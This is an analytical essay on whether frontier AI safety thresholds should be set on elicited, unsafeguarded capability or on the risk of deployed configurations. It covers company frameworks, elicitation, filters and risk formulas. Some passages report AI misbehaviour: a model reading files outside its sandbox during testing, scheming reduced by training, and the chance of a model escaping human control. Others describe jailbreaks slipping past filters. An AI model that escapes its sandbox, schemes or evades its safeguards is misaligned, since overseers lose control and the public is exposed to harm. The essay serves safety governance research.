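# Setting AI risk thresholds on unsafeguarded capability, on deployed risk, or on both

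## What is measured: elicited capability and the deployed configuration

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish safety frameworks, which are policies on when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection and how strong that protection must be. Under these policies, a developer measures something about a model, compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand, and takes agreed steps if the model exceeds it. The harms at issue are very large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

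A developer could measure what a model can do with its safeguards off and every available aid switched on, or what happens when people use the model as deployed, behind refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules. A safeguard here is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a capability the model still has, such as training the model to decline dangerous requests or securing its weights, the billions of numbers that hold everything it has learned, against theft. A model with alarming abilities and excellent safeguards will look dangerous on the first measurement and fairly safe on the second, and the dispute over where thresholds belong starts from this difference.

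### Drawing out what a model can do

A dangerous-capability evaluation begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause a harm and by what steps. Evaluators turn the difficult steps into tasks, give the tasks to the model and score the results. For biological weapons, OpenAI's tasks cover the stages from the first idea to the release of an agent, including troubleshooting laboratory work. But released models tend to refuse these tasks. A model that refuses a question about a virus scores zero on it even if it could have answered correctly, so the score depends on both the model's ability and its tendency to refuse.

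The remedy is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra computation or further training to draw out the most a model can do. Under section 3.1 of OpenAI's framework, an elicited evaluation should approximate the full capability that the adversary in the threat model could extract. Evaluators run the model at its highest-capability settings, which for current models mainly means letting it compute for longer before it answers. They use a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals, which may have to be a separate variant of the model. They also give it the best available scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it run code, search, keep notes and try again.

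OpenAI puts every model its framework covers through automated tests of this kind and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" that it set earlier. If doubt remains, its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts. OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold on all the evidence rather than on any single score.

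Small changes in the set-up affect the results. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into a working attack, and divides the work into 16 steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results for 41 such flaws, with five attempts at each and up to 300 turns per attempt. Mythos 5.1 completed 11.80 steps on average without being prompted to continue. When the test software told it to keep trying each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. The gain is modest, but it required only a prompt to continue, which a determined attacker would also think of.

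OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability, because tools and prompting methods keep improving after the test. It repeats this rule in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it published in May to cover new legal requirements in California and the European Union while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Google acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than its own assessors do, except in AI research, where it expects nobody to try much harder than Google.

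Removing a model's refusals can change it in other ways. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 because refusals were lowering the results. Even that version occasionally refused, and Anthropic thinks some of the reasoning faults its testers noticed may be more pronounced in it than in the released model. Measurements of "unsafeguarded" capability also still depend on an assumption about deployment. OpenAI tailors its elicitation effort to the access an adversary would have. If it planned to publish the weights, evaluators would also fine-tune the model (train it further), as anyone with a copy could. The result approximates what a particular adversary could get from the model, which may be much less than the most anyone could get.

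### One model, several configurations

People always encounter a model as part of a deployed configuration, which is the model together with the safeguards, tools, permissions and users it has in a particular use. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are different configurations that Anthropic built on identical weights.

The general public can use Fable 5.1. A probe reads the model's internal activity during each request and flags anything that looks related to cyberattack or cyberdefence. A second model then helps decide whether to block the exchange. If it is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic relaxes some of the safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successors it released in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

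The gap between the configurations is wide. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials (98 percent) on flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser. The trials used a test version without the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences, so this is not the success rate of attacks on real users. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its filters fired consistently across all the cyber tests, but it did not report separate scores for Fable. This result holds only for people who cannot get past the filters. Anthropic considers it extremely difficult, but not impossible, to jailbreak the filters by tricking them into letting a forbidden request through.

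Even "no safeguards" is ambiguous. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one passage and more permissive safeguards in another. The model still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. A vetted user's configuration is somewhere between the public one and the helpful-only version that evaluators use.

Configurations can also differ within one public product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, describes training the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access first and then widen access through a programme named Daybreak Blue.

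Staff at AI companies also use the models, often with permissions that no customer has. Google classifies internal deployments as "high-risk" when a model builds the company's own security infrastructure or automates AI research. The main worry there is misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend, so the safeguards differ. For internal use of Astra, OpenAI relies on stricter isolation, monitoring of all the model's actions and written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

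A test environment is also a configuration, sometimes with safeguards turned off and tools turned on. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning visible. Another outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness to read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

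### From capability to risk

Safety engineers distinguish the danger a thing would pose unprotected from the danger that is left after protection. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, define inherent risk as the level of risk before mitigations and residual risk as the level remaining after them. For a deployed AI model, one can write residual risk R as a sum over threat paths:

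R = Σᵢ (Nᵢ × fᵢ × hᵢ × Sᵢ)

A threat path i is one route by which one kind of actor could get from the model to a harm. For example, a novice might use a public account to get help with a known pathogen, or a criminal group might steal the weights. Nᵢ is the number of attempts in a given period, fᵢ is the probability that the safeguards fail in an attempt, hᵢ is the probability of harm once the actor has the capability, and Sᵢ is the severity of that harm, in deaths or dollars. R is the expected harm for the period. The formula also covers a misaligned model if an "attempt" means each time the model itself tries to do something harmful.

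| Term | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | Scale and openness of the deployment, account monitoring, threat intelligence, record of past incidents |
| Probability that safeguards fail (f) | Jailbreak testing of the deployed configuration, bug bounties, tests of the security around the weights |
| Probability of harm once the capability is available (h) | Elicited capability evaluations, trials of how much the model helps people with a task |
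| Severity (S) | Threat modelling, expert judgement, and capability evaluations where a stronger model opens the way to worse harms |

Google lists similar factors for a residual risk assessment: how effective the mitigations are, how likely and how serious misuse would be, how broad the deployment is, and how often related events have happened.

An elicited evaluation informs only part of h. A high score shows that the model can supply certain steps, but not whether a real person could then obtain the materials, do the manual work and avoid the police. Setting f to 1 on every path turns the formula into one for inherent risk, but the evaluation cannot establish that risk either, because it contains no information about N. A month of failed jailbreaks against a public product is evidence about f for people with accounts, but not for people who steal the weights. Someone who holds the weights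 can strip out the refusals and run the model without the filters, so the security around the weights is the only safeguard on that path.

The multiplication also oversimplifies. Attempts are not independent, because one jailbreak posted online raises f for everybody who reads it, and probably N as well. And since R is an average, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe can produce the same R as frequent smaller harms, though many decision-makers would not regard the two as equivalent.

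Developers also use marginal risk, which is the risk a deployment adds to what other available models and tools already pose. It depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found developers using several, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If each company compares its model with the latest rival model, total risk can climb even though each release adds little. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI, for instance, judges how much more a model helps with biological weapons than the tools available in 2021 did.

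### Where a threshold can go

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of unsafeguarded capability that triggers a required response. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. In the formula, capability thresholds apply to the evidence for h, and risk thresholds apply to R or to one path's share of it. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer can no longer call a deployment safe on the grounds that the model isn't capable enough, but the crossing alone does not show that the deployment is too dangerous.

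Older industries use risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, capabilities are easier to measure and there is little historical data for estimating the probability of harm.

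That leaves three answers to the question of where the limit should go:

- On unsafeguarded capability: once a model can do a certain dangerous thing with its safeguards off, the developer must respond in a set way, however good it believes the safeguards to be.
- On the risk of the deployed configuration: what counts is the harm people are likely to suffer, so a very capable model is acceptable if its safeguards hold the residual risk under the limit.
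- On both: capability and deployed risk each get a limit and a margin of their own, and a model has to satisfy the two checks separately.

An approach similar to the last answer is already used to assess companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates developers on whether they pair capability thresholds with safeguard thresholds and explain in advance why the pair would keep residual risk below a stated tolerance. It credits OpenAI with a partial version, in which the link between capability and safeguard thresholds is only a guideline.

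Structural engineers check a floor beam against two limit states, which are conditions beyond which a structure no longer meets a design requirement. The ultimate limit state concerns collapse and the safety of people, so the beam must not collapse under a rare, extreme load. The serviceability limit state concerns normal use, so the beam must not sag or vibrate too much under the people who cross it every day. Each check has its own loads and margins, and a beam can pass one and fail the other. An elicited evaluation of an AI model resembles the check under extreme load, and an evaluation of the deployed configuration resembles the check for everyday use. But a bouncing floor is a nuisance, whereas a failure of the safeguards on a deployed model could kill people, so the everyday check for AI cannot be as lenient as the one for beams.

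## The case for thresholds on unsafeguarded capability

People who favor thresholds on unsafeguarded capability doubt that safeguards will hold. A user may find a jailbreak, and anyone who steals the weights or downloads them after the developer publishes them can run the model without safeguards. In each case the model can still help with a biological weapon, so on this view a developer should judge the danger by what the model can do without its safeguards.

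Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, set out the reasoning in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). At the time, certain patterns of dialogue could get a model to cooperate with nearly any task, and he saw no guarantee that developers would fix this by any particular date. He thought even a fix would not be enough, because people with the weights could still undo the refusal training. He cited researchers who had done this cheaply to Meta's Llama 2 models.

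The argument from jailbreaks is weaker now than it was in 2024, since Anthropic, at least, considers its newest filters extremely difficult to get past. The argument from weight theft has not weakened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, also warns that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes required evaluators to assume that jailbreaks and theft were both possible, so they tested models without their safety training.

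### Early warning

Evaluators can test a model's capabilities during training, before release, but they cannot test safeguards until engineers have built them, and they learn how real attackers behave only after release. Early testing matters because strong safeguards take a long time to prepare. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of security around the weights, which may need a great deal of advance planning. The weights could also be stolen before launch. As METR points out, merely possessing a dangerous model is a risk if security is poor, and a company may possess one well before it has a product to assess.

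A capability result should also stay valid longer than a test of safeguards. A model's weights stay the same until someone retrains it, whereas a jailbreak can spread in a day and a product team may add tools or users at any time. The timetables in company policies are consistent with this reasoning. The Anthropic policy that METR examined required a new evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or after six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. Microsoft repeats its first-stage tests at least every six months.

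The six-month rules exist because capability also changes as people learn to get more out of the same weights. But it mostly rises, and fairly steadily, so a developer can allow for it by leaving a gap between the test result and the limit. It is much harder to choose a gap that would cover a jailbreak nobody has thought of yet.

### If-then commitments

In practice, this view takes the form of an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or even development until they are. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

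Once a model can do this, Karnofsky's commitment for the Carnegie Endowment allows the developer to deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

The ideal test would give such people basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group who had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Evaluators can substitute laboratory work on a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, but more often they use quick sets of questions, which are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails them is unlikely to be a competent adviser, but it may pass without being one. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the commitment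 takes effect when tests indicate that the tripwire is near.

For models that pass the easy tests, Karnofsky also proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. If the model did well, its developer would have no practical way left to show that it lacked the capability, and should arguably act as though the capability were present.

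METR found most of this structure across the industry in December 2025:

| Element | Policies that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

The last row matters because a capability threshold means little if refusals hide the capability. Magic and xAI are the two companies that METR credits with capability thresholds but not with full elicitation. xAI's limit for biology and chemistry is that the model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. This measures the model with its refusals on, so it is closer to a limit on the deployed configuration, despite METR's classification.

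If-then commitments are also politically attractive, because people who expect dangerous capabilities soon can sign the same commitment as people who think they will never arrive. The second group thinks it will require little more than some testing. The commitments give engineers a target too, since a company that expects to reach a tripwire in two years knows roughly what it has to build by then.

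Advocates also hope that a trigger fixed in advance will be harder to argue away. The Frontier Model Forum warns that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc. A limit on estimated risk can also be fixed in advance, but the estimate is easy to skew. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. Such estimates are highly unreliable, and a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to produce a low one. It is easier to determine whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory protocol.

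Koessler and colleagues would start from risk thresholds, which they consider more principled than capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model the paths from capability to harm. It would use the model to work out which capability would take the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. That capability becomes the threshold the company mainly relies on from day to day. Koessler and colleagues' case for capability thresholds is practical, and they expect it to weaken as risk estimates improve.

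### The biosafety threshold

Companies have come closest to agreeing on a threshold in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that six companies used slight variations on a single threshold. A model crosses it if, compared with other available resources, it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats.

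The wording still differed between companies. These are four of the versions in force in May 2025, some of which also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| Company | Whom the model would help | Compared with | Next tier up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other public research and tools | None listed |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources of 2023 | Substantial help for a moderately resourced state programme |
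| Microsoft | Someone of medium skill with a known weapon, or an expert with a new one | None stated | Someone of low skill with a known weapon, or an expert with a highly dangerous new one |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic technical background | Tools of 2021 | An expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that does all the work itself |

The choice of baseline, shown in the third column, could determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If a model helped a novice far more than the tools of 2021 did but only slightly more than today's public tools, it would cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Amazon's. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a fixed year may become too inflexible as conditions change, and it leaves the choice of baseline open.

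It also leaves "significant" undefined, so each developer must decide how much help is too much. Because no single test is enough to decide this, the Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Evaluators should ask whether the model does significantly better than the baseline at five things: generating or assessing ideas for a threat, acquiring materials and equipment, designing the weapon, releasing it, and carrying out biological research on its own. Trials with non-experts suit some of these questions, and exercises led by biosecurity specialists suit others. The Forum does not know how much evidence of each kind is enough.

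Anthropic has since tried to apply a threshold of this sort to models that are close to it. When it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. These results gave an early warning, but they did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether it was, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

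### What the trigger leaves open

A capability threshold sets when a developer should act, but it does not measure the risk before or after the developer responds. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this about its own threshold, and holds that crossing it should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues say that when a threshold has no direct link to a concrete accident or attack, a company struggles to justify the safeguards it attaches or to judge how strong they need to be.

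The threshold also gives the same result for a model behind strong safeguards and for one whose weights anyone can download. It concerns h in the risk formula above, but the two releases differ mostly in f, the probability that the safeguards fail. A regulator who knew only that both models had crossed the threshold would have no reason to treat them differently.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to fix this for biological and cyber misuse. They derive common thresholds from expected harm, using risk models that account for how the developer releases the model. They also object that current company thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. For automated AI research, they use the observed rate of AI progress instead of expected harm, which suggests that even people who prefer to reason from harm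 cannot yet do so for every risk.

Once most frontier models have crossed a threshold, it also no longer distinguishes between them. A model slightly past the novice threshold gets the same result as one far past it, so an evaluator needs another measure to tell which is more dangerous.

### Higher tiers and required safeguards

Supporters of capability thresholds answer the ranking problem by adding more thresholds. Karnofsky proposes one tripwire for helping a non-expert make a known kind of weapon and another for helping a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic set similar higher thresholds. Once every leading model can help a novice, a higher threshold can still distinguish the models that can help an expert.

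Frameworks with capability thresholds answer the complaint that they treat open and protected models alike by requiring a level of safeguards for each tier. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has one of the plainer schemes in METR's collection. Its second level of deployment protection must prevent a determined actor from reliably getting weapons advice through jailbreaks, and its fourth must withstand concerted attempts with state support. Parallel levels cover theft of the weights. A developer that publishes its weights cannot meet even the second level, so the required safeguards distinguish open releases from protected ones even though the capability threshold is the same for both. Google's version is looser because Google can approve an open release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

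Both replies depend on companies declaring that a model has crossed the threshold when it has, and Anthropic's history is the best available evidence of whether they will. In May 2025 it activated its third level of protection, ASL-3, after its argument that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low became too weak to rely on. It had no proof that the model had crossed the threshold, but a buffer should work without such proof. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) credits the policy with making Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks than they would otherwise have been. Researchers prioritized better filters largely because of the policy, and teams with other concerns had to cooperate.

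The next tier's safeguards would probably have had to stop state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company. He describes feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund (2026) for the research organisation GovAI, describes the same perverse incentive.

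Karnofsky is not neutral, since he led the revision he is defending. But he also helped design the approach he now criticises, and his admissions are awkward for his employer. His account is strong evidence against the claim that a capability trigger is hard to argue away. The temptation that Koessler and colleagues saw in risk estimates also affects judgements of capability once the required response is burdensome enough, and it seems to grow with that burden whichever quantity the threshold is set on. A capability threshold can still narrow what people argue about, but it did not do so enough in biology, where the tests stopped giving clear answers.

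In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause and stopped specifying safeguards more than one capability level ahead, but it kept its existing protections. The stronger measures became recommendations for the whole industry and still have their own section in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose. It also cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security against the most capable states is currently not possible.

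So the reply that points to higher tiers works best when the next tier requires something difficult that a company can build. For tiers beyond that, a company acting alone may have no response to a crossed threshold except a pause that it is unlikely to carry out.

A required level of safeguards is also difficult to verify, because a developer must attack its own deployed configuration and judge whether the protection is good enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' frameworks commonly ask for this assessment as a second step. Developers evaluate capabilities before adding safeguards, then analyse the residual risk or write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

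## The case for thresholds on the risk of the deployed configuration

Supporters of risk thresholds would use that analysis of residual risk to decide whether a developer may deploy a model. A model harms people when somebody misuses it or when it acts badly on its own, and the amount of harm depends on who has access, which tools it has and how well its safeguards work.

Suppose, using the risk formula above, that 2,000 people a year try to get help with a weapon from a model, that each one who gets past the safeguards has a 1-in-100,000 chance of carrying out an attack, and that an attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year if the safeguards fail in half of the attempts, and one death a year if they fail in one of every 200. The model is equally capable in both cases and crosses the same capability threshold.

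Attaching required safeguards to a capability threshold solves only part of the problem, because a developer still gets no credit for safeguards a hundred times better than required, or for admitting only a few hundred vetted users. Under a limit on deployed risk, a developer could use either form of extra protection to justify deploying a more capable model or opening it to more people, and so would have a reason to keep improving its safeguards after meeting the minimum.

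Some safety work reduces risk without changing what a model can do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, gives the example of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a training method cut scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. A developer could treat the remaining scheming as residual risk and decide whether to accept it. A capability threshold would not reflect the improvement, because the training changed how the model tends to behave without changing its abilities.

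### Limits in other industries

Aviation and nuclear regulators already set limits of this kind, and they allow less probability as the harm gets worse. The forum post *upper bounds on tolerable risk* collects such limits, including the American scale for aircraft. The scale's strictest level is the one-in-a-billion limit mentioned earlier. A "hazardous" failure may happen at most about once in ten million flight-hours, and a "major" one about once in 100,000. The limits can also depend on who is exposed. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

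Companies do not usually set the limit on the risks they create. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a think-tank comparison of nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, found that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable. AI has no equivalent, and according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for high-risk AI systems, no major jurisdiction has yet held the public deliberation needed to set acceptable failure rates. Fields such as emergency response have no accident record to draw on and no existing consensus about what is acceptable, so the deliberation would have to create that consensus.

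Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 for bringing the practice to frontier AI. A threshold might be that a system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They see several advantages. Such a threshold ties a company's conduct to the harms society cares about and helps the company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. It commits the company to act on its risk estimates, and makes it harder to decide after seeing an estimate that the risk was acceptable all along. It also leaves engineers free to replace a safeguard when they find a better one, whereas a rule that prescribes particular measures may lock in poor ones.

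Koessler and colleagues also acknowledge the objections to risk thresholds. The estimates are shaky, and whoever sets the limit must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safety measures may cost, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. They would therefore use risk thresholds mainly indirectly, to help set capability thresholds, much as American nuclear regulators use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate. A risk estimate may also count directly in a decision to deploy, but only as one consideration among several. They would not apply a threshold as a strict rule in either role.

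This is a large concession in practice, but it depends on how bad the estimates are. Researchers have since tried to improve them.

### Proposals to put numbers on acceptable risk

The newer work relies on risk modelling. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as combining tracing how a hazard could lead to harm with estimating how likely and severe that harm would be.

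*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts at Oxford that discussed sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm. In an example meant only to show the format, an 85 percent chance of minor harm and a 1 percent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while 95 percent and 5 percent might both be unacceptable. Better safeguards could move a system into a lower tier, and a developer that could not bring the risk down to an acceptable tier should not deploy the system. If numerical estimates were too uncertain, assessors would use detailed scenarios, and if those failed too, they would use the system's capabilities.

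Cybersecurity is the most promising place to start. Caputo and colleagues expect AI to cause small cyber incidents before large ones, because weak systems fall first, and existing reporting schemes would record many of them. Anterola and colleagues have worked through the arithmetic. For each kind of attack they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without. The difference, added up over all kinds of attack, is the harm that AI adds:

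ΔH = Σⱼ (Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ with AI − Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ without AI)

They then multiply the total by a number that depends on how the model is released. This number is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface, less than 1 for a model with restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model with published weights, which people can copy and strip of safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues set the harm without AI at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their other inputs are much less reliable. They describe the values as illustrative, and the evidence is weakest for the effect of release conditions, the input that distinguishes a deployed configuration from the bare model. For biology, they judged the evidence too weak to support any number.

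In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that AI systems run by a government or an outside agency read each developer's code, training runs and research notes, and forecast the probability of specified disasters up to a year ahead. If the probability rose above a limit, the developer would have to pause until it came down. He objects to capability tripwires because a dangerous change may happen in an ability that nobody is measuring.

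Each forecast is for a specified deployment. Abaluck's example is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 to the public without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. Comparing this with a forecast for the same release with the safeguards in place would give an estimate of how much they reduce the risk. Abaluck leaves setting the risk limit for later work, but says that a 10 percent risk of extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action.

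### What developers leave out

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five company safety frameworks, none later than March 2025. It finds that none of them sets out a process for estimating how likely the developer is to overlook a dangerous capability, to test for one and miss it, or to lack adequate safeguards, or how much risk would remain after every available safeguard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the essay, though the three writers speak only for themselves.

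Developers can easily overlook the chance that a model has a capability their tests missed. A framework may promise protections for models that reach a threshold, but the company can apply them only to models it believes have reached it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and its tests would miss the capability one time in four but never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model still has the capability is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.80), or about 6 percent. A developer that treats the clean result as proof that the capability is absent ignores this remaining chance.

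Collman and colleagues also object that frameworks deal with a list of foreseeable dangers and ignore the rest. In the formula, R includes only the threat paths that somebody has thought of, so a full estimate needs an allowance for the others. Collman and colleagues accept that this allowance may be a guess, provided the developer publishes and updates it. They point out that NASA frequently publishes its estimated likelihood of catastrophic failure together with the level at which it would stop.

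The essay is partly out of date, since it says jailbreak protections collapse within days or minutes of release, which no longer fits the best-defended models, and it reviews a 2023 version of OpenAI's framework. Its main complaint has held up better. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored OpenAI's newer framework zero on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies' risk thresholds are often implicit in the measures they choose. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls for quantifying phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in biology so that limits can be enforced consistently.

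However, Collman and colleagues' views are hard to reconcile with looking only at deployment. They think that training a model can itself be catastrophically dangerous, and they expect honest estimates to show that developers should stop.

### Absolute or marginal risk

A threshold can limit absolute risk or marginal risk, which is the risk that one deployment adds. The case for marginal risk is that it measures what a decision changes. If terrorists can already get all the help they need from a published model, keeping a similar one off the market protects few people. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that marginal risk is also easier to estimate, because evaluators can compare two situations without knowing the probability of catastrophe in either. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be no more dangerous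 than the existing state of the art. This works for railways because existing railways are acceptably safe, but nobody has shown that existing frontier AI is.

The argument for limiting absolute risk is that people are exposed to the total risk. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, or more than 11 percent a year. Few people would tolerate that risk just because other laboratories were equally careless. Caputo and colleagues likewise stress that society accepts risk from all AI companies collectively, while most discussion concerns one company at a time.

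Comparing each model with its rivals lets risk build up over successive releases. Suppose each release may raise the yearly probability of a catastrophe by a tenth of its current value, and then becomes part of the baseline for the next. After 20 releases, the probability could be almost seven times what it was (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7) without any developer breaking the rule. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* attributes the problem to baselines that include the most dangerous models already available. Safety can also fall abruptly if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards and others cite it as a reason to weaken theirs. Several companies' frameworks would allow this.

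Even a single decision to match a rival's weaker safeguards may add more risk than it seems to. Williams and colleagues argue that it leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, increase with the number of people using poorly protected models. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 percent.

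Measuring marginal risk against a baseline fixed in the past keeps the limit from rising as rivals take more risk, but it does not cap total risk. Ten companies could each use their full allowance and all stay within their limits. Capping the total would require someone able to add up all developers' estimates and divide an overall allowance among them. Marginal risk against current rivals is still useful for judging whether one company's restraint would achieve anything, but a limit based on it would shift as the rivals' risk changed.

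### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Critics of risk thresholds point out that if an event has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident only that its probability is below about 3/n per trial. To show from experience alone that a deployment has less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, a developer would need about 30,000 years of deployment without a catastrophe.

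Other industries face the same difficulty, since no aircraft design flies three billion hours before regulators approve it. Engineers break a possible accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. Nuclear analysts, as Ziosi and colleagues describe, work backwards from an accident to its causes and forwards from an initial fault to its possible outcomes. AI risk modellers have borrowed these methods, but where they lack historical data they may have to ask experts for estimates, and the errors in those estimates compound. If a calculation multiplies five numbers, each uncertain by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 12 if the errors are independent, or 243 if they all go in the same direction.

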